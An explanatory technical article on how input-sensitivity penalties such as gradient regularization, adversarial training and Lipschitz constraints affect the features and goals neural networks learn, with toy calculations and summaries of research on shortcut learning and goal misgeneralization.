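# Does penalizing input sensitivity change what features or goals a neural network learns?

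## What do input sensitivity, features and goals mean here?

A sensitivity penalty is any training term or constraint that makes a neural network's output change less when its input changes slightly. Engineers use such penalties mostly to make image classifiers robust, because small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can change an ordinary network's answer. Some methods penalize steep slopes in the network's output, some cap the slope, and some train the network on perturbed inputs. These methods can lower sensitivity, but it is much less clear whether they also change which properties of an image the network uses to classify it or, if the network controls an agent, which outcome the agent pursues.

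### Sensitivity, computed by hand

Take a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds using only two numbers. The number x₁ describes the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and x₂ describes the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The network computes the score

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + max(0, 4x₂)

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive.

An input gradient is the derivative of a network's output or loss with respect to its input. In the example network, the input gradient of the output is (3, 4) where x₂ is positive and (3, 0) where it is negative, with lengths 5 and 3. A waterbird on water gets a score of 7, where the slope of the logistic loss (a standard training loss for two classes) with respect to the score is only about −0.0009. The loss gradient at that input therefore has a length of about 0.0046, while the output gradient has a length of 5. A confident network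 can thus have tiny loss gradients even where its output is sensitive to the input.

Most classifiers have several outputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, with one row per output. If the network also had a landbird score equal to −f, its Jacobian at a waterbird on water would have the rows (3, 4) and (−3, −4). A step of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would then change the outputs by 5 and −5. Together, these changes move the output vector a distance of about 7.07, the most that any step of that length can produce there.

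Gradients and Jacobians describe a function at one point. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For f it is 5, because the score rises by 5 between (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are a distance of 1 apart, and no pair has a larger ratio. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the general rule that the constant of a single-output function equals the greatest length of its gradient, provided that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain.

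Nobody can check every possible input to a real network. The gradients at sampled inputs give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound. The upper bound can be loose even for tiny networks. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes the absolute value of x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two layers can stretch by √2, so the product is 2.

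### Features and shortcuts

A feature is a function of the input that helps predict the label or the reward. The bird and the background are both features if most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water. The bird is the core feature, the one that the designer wants the network to use and that still predicts the label in new settings. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. A landbird photographed over water is a conflict case, an input for which the core feature and the shortcut imply different answers. The toy network misclassifies it because −3 + 4 is positive.

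*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the concept of shortcut learning. It sorts decision rules by how far they generalize. Some work only on the training data, some also work on new data from the same source, and the intended rule also works on data that differ systematically. Shortcuts are rules of the second kind, which fail on data that differ systematically. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to separate stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did very well on new images of that kind, but its performance fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Ordinary held-out test data could not have exposed this, because position predicts shape there too.

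"Shortcut" has had other meanings. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in the literature: a feature that fails under a shift in the data, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that small adversarial changes can disturb. The adversarial definition is no use for asking whether sensitivity penalties remove shortcuts, because it nearly makes the answer "yes" by definition. It also fits the bird example badly, because replacing a lake with a forest requires a very large change to the pixels.

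Reliance is how much a network's output depends on a feature, measured by altering that feature alone. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) test for it by redrawing the feature's values at random, so that they carry no information about the label, and measuring accuracy again. If bird and background always agree in the toy data and the two classes are equally common, randomizing the background lowers the toy network's accuracy from 100% to 75%, and all the errors are landbirds over water.

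*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a network might rely on the background even when the bird is the better guide. The paper separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers built artificial data with one core and one shortcut feature, and multiplied each by an adjustable factor before embedding it in the input to vary its availability. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had a factor 64 times larger, networks still relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Networks showed the same bias on pictures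 of a circle and a square, where the researchers varied availability by changing how many pixels each shape covered.

That multiplying factor is roughly the feature's scale, which is how far the input must move, in the chosen norm, to change the feature's value. If the score has to rise by a fixed amount between one class and the other, a large-scale feature lets it rise gradually, while a small-scale feature requires a steep slope and therefore high sensitivity.

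A feature's scale is different from its simplicity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that uses the feature as well as possible. A single straight cut can separate two groups of points whether they are far apart or very close together, so a simple feature can have any scale.

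### Representing a feature without relying on it

A network represents a feature when its hidden layers carry information about it, even if that information doesn't affect the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give an example in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They trained a network on a version in which background and bird type always agreed. On test images of all four combinations, its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that information.

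This network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, which may account for some of its knowledge of birds. But a similar gap appeared in networks without pretraining. These networks were trained on images with an easy digit in one half and a harder image in the other, and the two halves always matched. They scored 0% on the worst combination of mismatched halves. Yet a simple linear classifier could still identify the harder feature from the last convolutional layer with high accuracy in two of the three versions of the task, all but the one with the largest difference in difficulty. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data was often enough to make the networks rely on the core feature instead.

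### A goal as what the agent does when cues come apart

An agent is trained with rewards instead of labels, and its goal is the outcome it pursues, which corresponds to a feature that a classifier relies on. Nobody can currently determine such a goal from the weights, so researchers define it by behavior. They put the agent in a situation where two cues that agreed in training disagree, and see which one it follows.

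Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new settings, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example is from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on varied, computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The definition requires competence because an agent that got stuck would show a loss of skill and reveal little about its goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

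"Ran to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the companion network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had produced two different proxies for the coin, so anyone making a claim about "the goal" has to specify whether they mean the policy's or the value estimate's.

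*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines conflict cases for agents. It calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. If such levels are rare enough in training, a policy that always pursues the proxy scores close to the best possible, so ordinary reward maximization does little to rule it out. Which goal the agent then pursues depends on the biases of the network and the training method, and a sensitivity penalty could conceivably change those biases.

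The behavioral definition is of little use unless agents choose consistently when cues that coincided in training are separated. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents trained to reach particular colored shapes in mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, recorded which it reached first, and fitted one preference score per object. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Such preferences seem coherent within an agent, but they do not carry over from one set-up to another.

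### Three things a penalty could do

The least interesting possibility is that the penalty only shrinks the network's score. Multiplying the toy network's score by 0.1 lowers its Lipschitz constant from 5 to 0.5 but leaves every answer the same, including the wrong one for the landbird over water. Any perturbation that fooled the network before the rescaling therefore still fools it.

A penalty could instead change reliance. Swapping the two weights makes the score 4x₁ + max(0, 3x₂), which gives the landbird over water a correct score of −1. The Lipschitz constant is still 5, so reliance can change without any drop in sensitivity. It can also stay the same when sensitivity drops tenfold.

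The third possibility is that training changes what the network represents. This would happen if training removed the background unit, and retraining the last layer could not then recover the information about the background. If training only set the unit's output weight to zero, the network would stop relying on the background but would still represent it.

| Test | Procedure | What it can detect |
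|---|---|---|
| Randomizing one feature | Redraw the feature independently of the label; compare accuracy and outputs | Changed reliance |
| Accuracy on conflict cases | Test on inputs where core feature and shortcut disagree | Changed reliance, as a shift in which cue wins |
| Gradient direction | Compare the direction of the output's input gradient with and without the penalty | Whether more than shrinkage has happened, since shrinkage alters only length |
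| Linear readout | Train a linear classifier to recover the feature from a hidden layer | Changed representation |
| Transfer to new tasks | Freeze the hidden layers and train a new last layer on other labels | Changed representation, where the new task needs the feature |

Each test can mislead. In the network with swapped weights, randomizing the background doesn't reduce accuracy, but the background still changes the score by 3, which is why Shah and colleagues compare outputs as well as accuracy. With photographs, it is also hard to alter one feature alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard image classifier kept 80% of its accuracy after texture was smoothed away, but only 28% after local shape was scrambled. It concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to the common view that texture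 dominates. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objected that the two operations destroy different amounts of information about the class. When the amounts were matched, all five convolutional networks tested did worse after blurring than after shape distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture. The second paper also replaced the scrambling with a gentler distortion, so the matching may not explain the whole reversal.

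Conflict cases avoid the problem of matching damage, but they answer a narrower question: which cue the network follows. Studies often report the result as a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. Studies need to report the two accuracies separately, because a penalty that damaged texture recognition without improving shape recognition would increase the measured "shape bias".

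Gradient direction takes little compute to find, but it describes only the effect of very small input changes. In CoinRun, the critic's gradient map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin could still have mattered. Comparing the critic's values with and without a visible coin showed that the coin made no discernible difference.

A linear readout needs an untrained network as a baseline, because Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could recover an object's color perfectly from a convolutional layer with random weights. The share of a layer's variation that a feature accounts for is also a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that output an easy and a hard feature equally well, although the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last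 hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. If a feature accounts for less variation after a penalty, that is therefore weak evidence that it matters less. Erasing the feature's information from the hidden layer and checking whether the answers change is a stronger test, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it assumes the information can be removed cleanly.

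## How is input sensitivity penalized during training?

The oldest method adds a charge for steep slopes to the loss. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s as double backpropagation, although Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, note that slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. For an input x with label y, training minimizes

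L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, ∇ₓL is its input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives backward from the loss, runs once to find ∇ₓL. It then runs again, through the first computation, to find how each weight affects the squared length of that gradient.

### Loss, probability and logit gradients

A classifier first computes raw scores called logits. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities, and the loss compares the probabilities with the label. A penalty can apply to the input gradient at any of these stages. Varga and colleagues derive how they are related. If p is the vector of probabilities, y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J is the Jacobian of the logits, then

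∇ₓL = (p − y)ᵀJ

As the network becomes confident and correct, p approaches y, so the loss gradient approaches zero for any fixed J. Softmax flattens out when one probability is close to 1, so the probability gradient also approaches zero, but the logit Jacobian does not.

A network can therefore reduce a penalty on the loss gradient or the probability gradient just by becoming more confident. Doubling the score of the toy bird network leaves all its answers unchanged and doubles its output gradient. But for the waterbird on water, the score rises from 7 to 14 and the loss gradient shrinks about 550-fold, from 0.0046 to 0.0000083. The probability gradient shrinks by about the same factor. Small loss gradients therefore don't show that a network has stopped using the background. A network can't reduce a logit penalty this way, but it can do so by shrinking all its scores.

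The choice of penalty also matters in practice. Varga and colleagues trained networks on only 200 images per class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A logit penalty raised accuracy from 49.56% to 52.49%. Double backpropagation gave 48.72%, no clear change given the variation between runs. On handwritten digits, double backpropagation did at least as well as the logit penalty. The researchers found that penalties computed after the softmax needed more careful tuning, because the gradients they penalize shrink during training.

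### Penalizing the whole Jacobian

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalize all the logit gradients at once:

L + (λ/2)‖J‖²_F

The squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand passes for ImageNet. Their algorithm estimates it instead:

1. For each image, draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class.
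2. Take the dot product of v with the logits, which gives a single number.
3. Backpropagate that number to the input and square the length of the resulting gradient.
4. Multiply by the number of classes, C, and average over the batch.
5. Backpropagate the result to the weights.

The average of this estimate over all possible v is exactly ‖J‖²_F. (One formula in the paper omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.) For the two-output version of the bird network at a waterbird on water, the true value is 50, and a single draw can give anything from 0 to 100. These errors largely cancel across a batch. With 100 images per batch and one draw per image, digit classifiers trained this way had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as those trained with the exact penalty. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 without reducing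 accuracy. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced it to 4.6.

Other estimators need fewer backward passes. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) draws the random vector in the input space and measures how much the Jacobian stretches it, which takes only a forward pass. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalize the loss gradient but estimate its length from the change in the loss over a short step in the input.

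### Training with noise

Noise can reduce sensitivity without an explicit penalty. Suppose that training adds fresh Gaussian noise n, with variance σ² in every coordinate, to each input, and that the loss is the squared error. Let r = f(x) − y be the residual, the error on the clean input. For small noise, f(x + n) is approximately f(x) + Jn plus a curvature term that is quadratic in n. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise cancels the terms linear in n and leaves

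‖r‖² + σ²‖J‖²_F + σ² r·Δf

plus terms of order σ⁴. Here J is the Jacobian of the network's output, and Δf is the sum of the output's second derivatives over all input coordinates. The middle term is a Jacobian penalty of strength σ². Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, prove a variant in which the target receives the same noise as the input, so that the penalty pulls J toward the identity matrix instead of zero.

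The curvature term has no lower bound, so minimizing the expanded formula directly can go wrong. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for training, the penalty reduces to a form with only first derivatives. Intuitively, squared error pulls the output toward the average label for each input, where the residuals average to zero. Bauer and Müller add that the curvature term is exactly zero within a single linear region of a ReLU network, a network whose hidden units compute max(0, z).

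Bishop's term contains the output's Jacobian, which does not vanish when the error does, although Finlay and Oberman cite his result as if it applied to the penalty on the loss gradient. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. With two classes this is the logistic loss, and the same expansion gives ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇f‖² plus a curvature term. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for confident predictions, so small noise has little effect on them.

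In randomized smoothing, the network trains on noisy inputs, and the classifier then makes each prediction by averaging the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. According to Finlay and Oberman, this takes tens of thousands of evaluations. The averaging limits sensitivity whatever the network's weights are. If the network's output for a class always lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the average cannot exceed about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The stability of a smoothed classifier is therefore weak evidence about the features its network learned.

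### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging perturbation within a budget ε. It minimizes the average over the training data of

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm p determines what counts as a small change. With p = 2, the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, and with p = ∞, it limits how much any single pixel can change.

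The maximum is too hard to find exactly in a deep network, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Helland and VanHoudnos describe the procedure in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. Each step moves the image a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. If the result exceeds the budget or the valid range of pixel values, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed image. After several steps, training updates the weights using the final image. With p = ∞, each step changes every pixel by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient sign method takes only one such step.

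For a small budget, L(x + δ) is approximately L(x) + δ·∇ₓL. Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible value of δ·∇ₓL within the budget, so the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm q is called the dual of p. Suppose the loss gradient is (3, 4) and ε = 0.1. With p = 2, the worst step is (0.06, 0.08) and raises the loss by 0.5, which is ε times the gradient's length of 5. With p = ∞, the worst step is (0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.7, which is ε times 3 + 4. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result and shows that the penalty is half as strong if training averages the clean and perturbed losses. Random noise changes the loss much less than the worst step of the same length, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. In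 a 784-pixel image, the change is typically about 1/28 as large.

Double backpropagation penalizes the squared length of the gradient, but this derivation gives the unsquared length. Finlay and Oberman obtain the square by replacing the fixed limit on the size of the perturbation δ with a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2c), which allows larger perturbations but penalizes them more. The first-order penalty on the gradient is then (c/2)‖∇ₓL‖². Their bound also accounts for curvature, but it holds only when c is less than 1/K, where K is the largest curvature of the loss.

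TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimizes the clean loss plus the largest difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. That difference is zero when the perturbation δ is zero, and it has no first-order term in δ. Helland and VanHoudnos show that its second-order term penalizes a weighted Jacobian, with strength proportional to ε².

### Where the equivalences fail

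The first-order formula can be badly wrong once the budget is large enough to reach the decision boundary. For the toy network's waterbird on water, a budget of 1.5 with p = 2 gives a predicted worst-case loss of about 0.008. The true worst point within that budget is about (−0.12, 0), where the score is −0.35 and the loss is 0.89, over a hundred times the prediction. The prediction is too low because the loss is almost flat where the network is confidently right and steep beyond the boundary.

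Doubling the score reduces the first-order penalty about 550-fold but raises the true worst-case loss from 0.89 to 1.11. Adversarial training with a large enough perturbation budget therefore penalizes the overconfidence that lowers a loss-gradient penalty. For the imperceptible perturbations that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested on image classifiers, however, the first-order term seemed to dominate.

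In ReLU networks, the gradient at a point can also be a poor guide to sensitivity nearby, because the slope jumps at kinks. Take a landbird with a background value of −0.1, just on the land side of the toy network's kink. A step of just over 0.68 can change the answer if it crosses into the region where the background matters, even though the output gradient at the starting point, (3, 0), suggests that the step must be at least 1. A penalty on the gradient at this point, however strong, has no effect on the background weight.

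Gradient masking occurs when gradients shrink at the data points but attacks still succeed. Multiplying the toy network's score by 20 makes the loss gradient at the waterbird on water so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust, but a step just over 1.41 long still changes its answer.

Defensive distillation, a historical example, trains a network at a high softmax temperature (dividing the logits by a large number before the softmax) and then trains a second network on the first one's softened predictions. In experiments in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, a distilled network seemed robust to attacks computed at one temperature but was fragile to attacks computed at another. Finlay and Oberman explain such failures with a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The bound is the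 gap between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin, divided by the loss's Lipschitz constant, so reducing that constant doesn't raise the bound if the gap shrinks by the same factor. They therefore also test their networks with attacks that use no gradients.

A network could also, in principle, be flat at every training point and steep in between. Varga and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and found that ordinary training did not produce such networks in their experiments. But their evidence was good accuracy and small gradients at new points, which do not rule out adversarial inputs near those points.

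### Constraining every layer

Lipschitz constraints apply at all inputs, including those far from the data. They work by limiting the layer-by-layer upper bound described earlier. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value s₁, the most that W can stretch any vector. Luo and colleagues review several ways to control it:

- A spectral-norm penalty adds (λ/2)s₁² for every layer to the loss.
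- Spectral normalization divides W by s₁, so that the layer's constant is at most 1. An inexpensive procedure called power iteration estimates s₁ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose.
- Parseval networks push every singular value toward 1 by penalizing the size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix.

If the constant K is known, a classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change within a distance equal to the margin between its top two logits divided by √2 × K. When the two-output bird network is given a waterbird on water, the margin is 14 and K is 7.07, so no step shorter than 1.4 can change the answer. The shortest step that does change it is 1.41. Guarantees for real networks are usually much looser, because computing K exactly is NP-hard and engineers have to use upper bounds.

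Constraints can also prevent a network from representing functions that satisfy them. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that a ReLU network must be linear if no layer stretches distances by more than a factor of 1 and the network has slope 1 almost everywhere, so it cannot compute the absolute value |x|. Scaling the two-layer network for |x| to meet the limit on each layer gives only |x|/2, because each ReLU discards half of its input range.

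Their solution is GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of units. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. If the first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (−1/√2, 1/√2) returns exactly |x|. To keep the weight matrices orthonormal, with all singular values equal to 1, they repeatedly replace W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), a procedure called Björck orthonormalization.

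Two papers from 2026 apply Jacobian penalties inside the network. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, penalize the Jacobian from the input to each successive layer, and update it during the forward pass to avoid double backpropagation. The paper describes the cost both as that of an ordinary forward pass and as d times that, where d is the number of inputs. For a full Jacobian the second figure is right, which makes the method expensive for images. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, uses a cheaper penalty, the average over layers of

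Σ φ′(z)²‖w‖²

where the sum runs over a layer's units, w is a unit's vector of incoming weights and φ′(z) is the slope of its activation function. This is the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian, so it ignores how successive layers amplify or cancel each other.

In 960 training runs, mostly comparing regularizers on small fully connected networks, DREG averaged 76.70% accuracy, against 76.27% with no regularizer. Its leads over spectral normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, were not statistically significant. The earlier paper's comparison with input-gradient penalties is also weak, because the penalty was probably too small to test the method. In that paper's smallest ReLU network, the mean input gradient was 0.169 without the penalty and 0.170 with it.

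### Cost per training step

| Method | Where it acts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Training points | A further backward pass through the gradient computation |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | Training points and a short step away | About 50% more training time on ImageNet |
| Jacobian penalty, one random projection | Training points | About 1.3 to 2 times ordinary training |
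| Gaussian noise | Random points near the data | Almost nothing |
| PGD adversarial training, k steps | High-loss points within the budget | k extra forward and backward passes |
| Randomized smoothing | All inputs, through averaging | Little in training; tens of thousands of evaluations per prediction |
| Spectral normalization | All inputs | Power iteration for each weight matrix |
| GroupSort with orthonormal weights | All inputs | Two or three Björck iterations per forward pass, and 15 or more at the end of training |
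| DREG | Training points, layer by layer | An extra sum over units, without double backpropagation |

With ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each training update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Finlay and Oberman report that two ImageNet studies from 2018 used dozens or hundreds of graphics processors for over a week, while training with their own finite-difference penalty took 33 hours on four consumer cards.

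### Lipschitz-constrained transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to constrain. Their self-attention layers mix information between tokens (words or parts of words) using weights that depend on products of the token vectors. As those vectors grow, a small change to one of them can change the output by an ever larger amount. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard dot-product attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. A small input change here means a small change to the token vectors, because words themselves can't be changed by tiny amounts.

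Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the transformer architecture to make a Lipschitz bound possible. They divided the dot products in attention by the vector dimension d instead of √d and removed layer normalization, which rescales activations. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, which can double the Lipschitz bound at every layer. They replaced this sum with a weighted average that gives the block's output a weight of 1/N in a network of N layers.

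They also constrained the weight matrices after every training step. One of their methods, spectral soft cap, reduces singular values above a chosen maximum and leaves smaller ones almost unchanged, whereas spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix. They proved that the cap holds when training uses Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum size.

A small transformer with a sensitivity bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare text. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 reached only 21.2% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required relaxing the weight limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴, which is too high to guarantee much about the model's sensitivity. Its actual sensitivity may be far lower, because the bound is calculated from the worst case at every layer. The model's largest activation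 on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, but activation size does not measure how much the output changes when the input does.

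## When does a penalty only rescale a network, and when does it change what the network uses?

Shrinking the toy bird network's score made it less sensitive without changing any of its answers. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has Lipschitz constant 1 and makes the same decisions, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the largest score the largest. A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't rule out any decision rule, even one that relies entirely on a shortcut.

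Their Proposition 1 goes further and applies to any rule that sorts inputs into two classes, provided that each class is a closed set (in practice, that the classes do not touch). For any such rule, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has the right sign at every input, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The proof builds this function from the distance between an input and the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved, so the slope never exceeds 1.

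The toy bird network shows how the signed distance to the decision boundary differs from the score divided by 5. For a landbird over land, division gives −0.6, while the signed distance gives −1 because the nearest boundary is a distance of 1 away. The signed distance therefore guarantees a larger safe radius for the same decision. Both functions give a landbird over water a score of 0.2 and misclassify it as a waterbird.

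To test how much a constrained network can fit, Béthune and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing images. A small network with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images but only 1%, the level of chance, on new ones. A second network, trained with a loss that rewards wide margins, fitted 99.8% of the random labels, and its predictions on 91% of the training images stayed the same under any perturbation up to 36/255 in Euclidean length. Photographs are usually much further apart than that, so a network's output can change slowly between two of them and still give them different labels. Robustness to perturbations therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything meaningful.

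Ordinary training often raises a network's sensitivity without making it more accurate. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the network's scores grow without limit, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity if training drives this loss to zero. When they trained an unconstrained network on MNIST, the largest spectral norm among its layers grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed around 99%. A penalty that only reversed this growth would make the network less confident and change little else.

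### Why training under a limit still changes the answers

Training doesn't choose among decision rules directly. It minimizes a loss, and the loss depends on the size of the scores. For labels y = ±1, Béthune and colleagues write the logistic loss as

−log σ(τ y f(x))

where σ turns a score into a probability. They call τ the temperature, although it multiplies the score, whereas the usual softmax temperature divides it. Multiplying τ by ten has the same effect as raising the Lipschitz limit tenfold, so only the product of the two matters.

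Suppose two inputs from opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart and the Lipschitz limit is 1. Their scores can then differ by at most 1. If the network gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5, it assigns each correct class a probability of only 62% at τ = 1, and it can raise its confidence on one input only by lowering it on the other. At τ = 10, the same scores give each correct class a probability of 99.3%, so this trade-off barely matters.

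This competition can make training misclassify a small group. In one example, 10% of the data lies at position 0 on a line and has the label +1, while 45% lies at each of the positions −1 and 1 and has the label −1. A function with slope 1 can classify everything correctly, with a score of 0.5 in the middle and −0.5 on either side. At τ = 1, however, the loss is lowest when the score is about −1.34 in the middle and −2.34 on either side, which misclassifies the whole middle group. Training classifies that group correctly only when τ exceeds ln 17, or about 2.83. Doubling the distance between the groups halves this threshold.

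Béthune and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. Each of their two classes had a large cluster with 90% of its examples and a small one with 10%. At low τ the network treated the small clusters as noise, and at high τ it fitted them. Conflict cases such as landbirds over water often form small groups like these, so a tight limit could plausibly leave a network relying on the background because the exceptions are too few to justify the slope needed to fit them.

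On CIFAR-10, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 40.6% accuracy at τ = 0.25 and 62.8% at τ = 8. The share of images on which it was provably correct within a radius of 36/255 was highest at τ = 2, at 44.6%. *LipSSD* (2026) also uses τ for object detection, but only in the classification part of the loss, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it for labeling individual pixels.

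### Rescaling after training compared with a limit during training

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compares these two operations directly. The paper is about calibration. When a well-calibrated network reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a number T chosen on held-out data. This also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by T, so temperature and Lipschitz constant describe the same scale.

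Temperature scaling can't make a network more robust, because it divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the temperature T, which leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training does change robustness, and it also changes accuracy. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10. The signed calibration error is negative when the network is underconfident. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, limited here to perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.

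| Lipschitz limit in training | Accuracy | Signed calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | −3.2 | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 1.5 | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 5.5 | 32.8% |

Dividing the last network's output by 128 would give a function with Lipschitz constant 1 and 88.6% accuracy, but training with a limit of 1 produced a function with 63.1% accuracy. Since an accurate function with that constant exists, the 25-point gap must come from which functions give a low loss under the limit.

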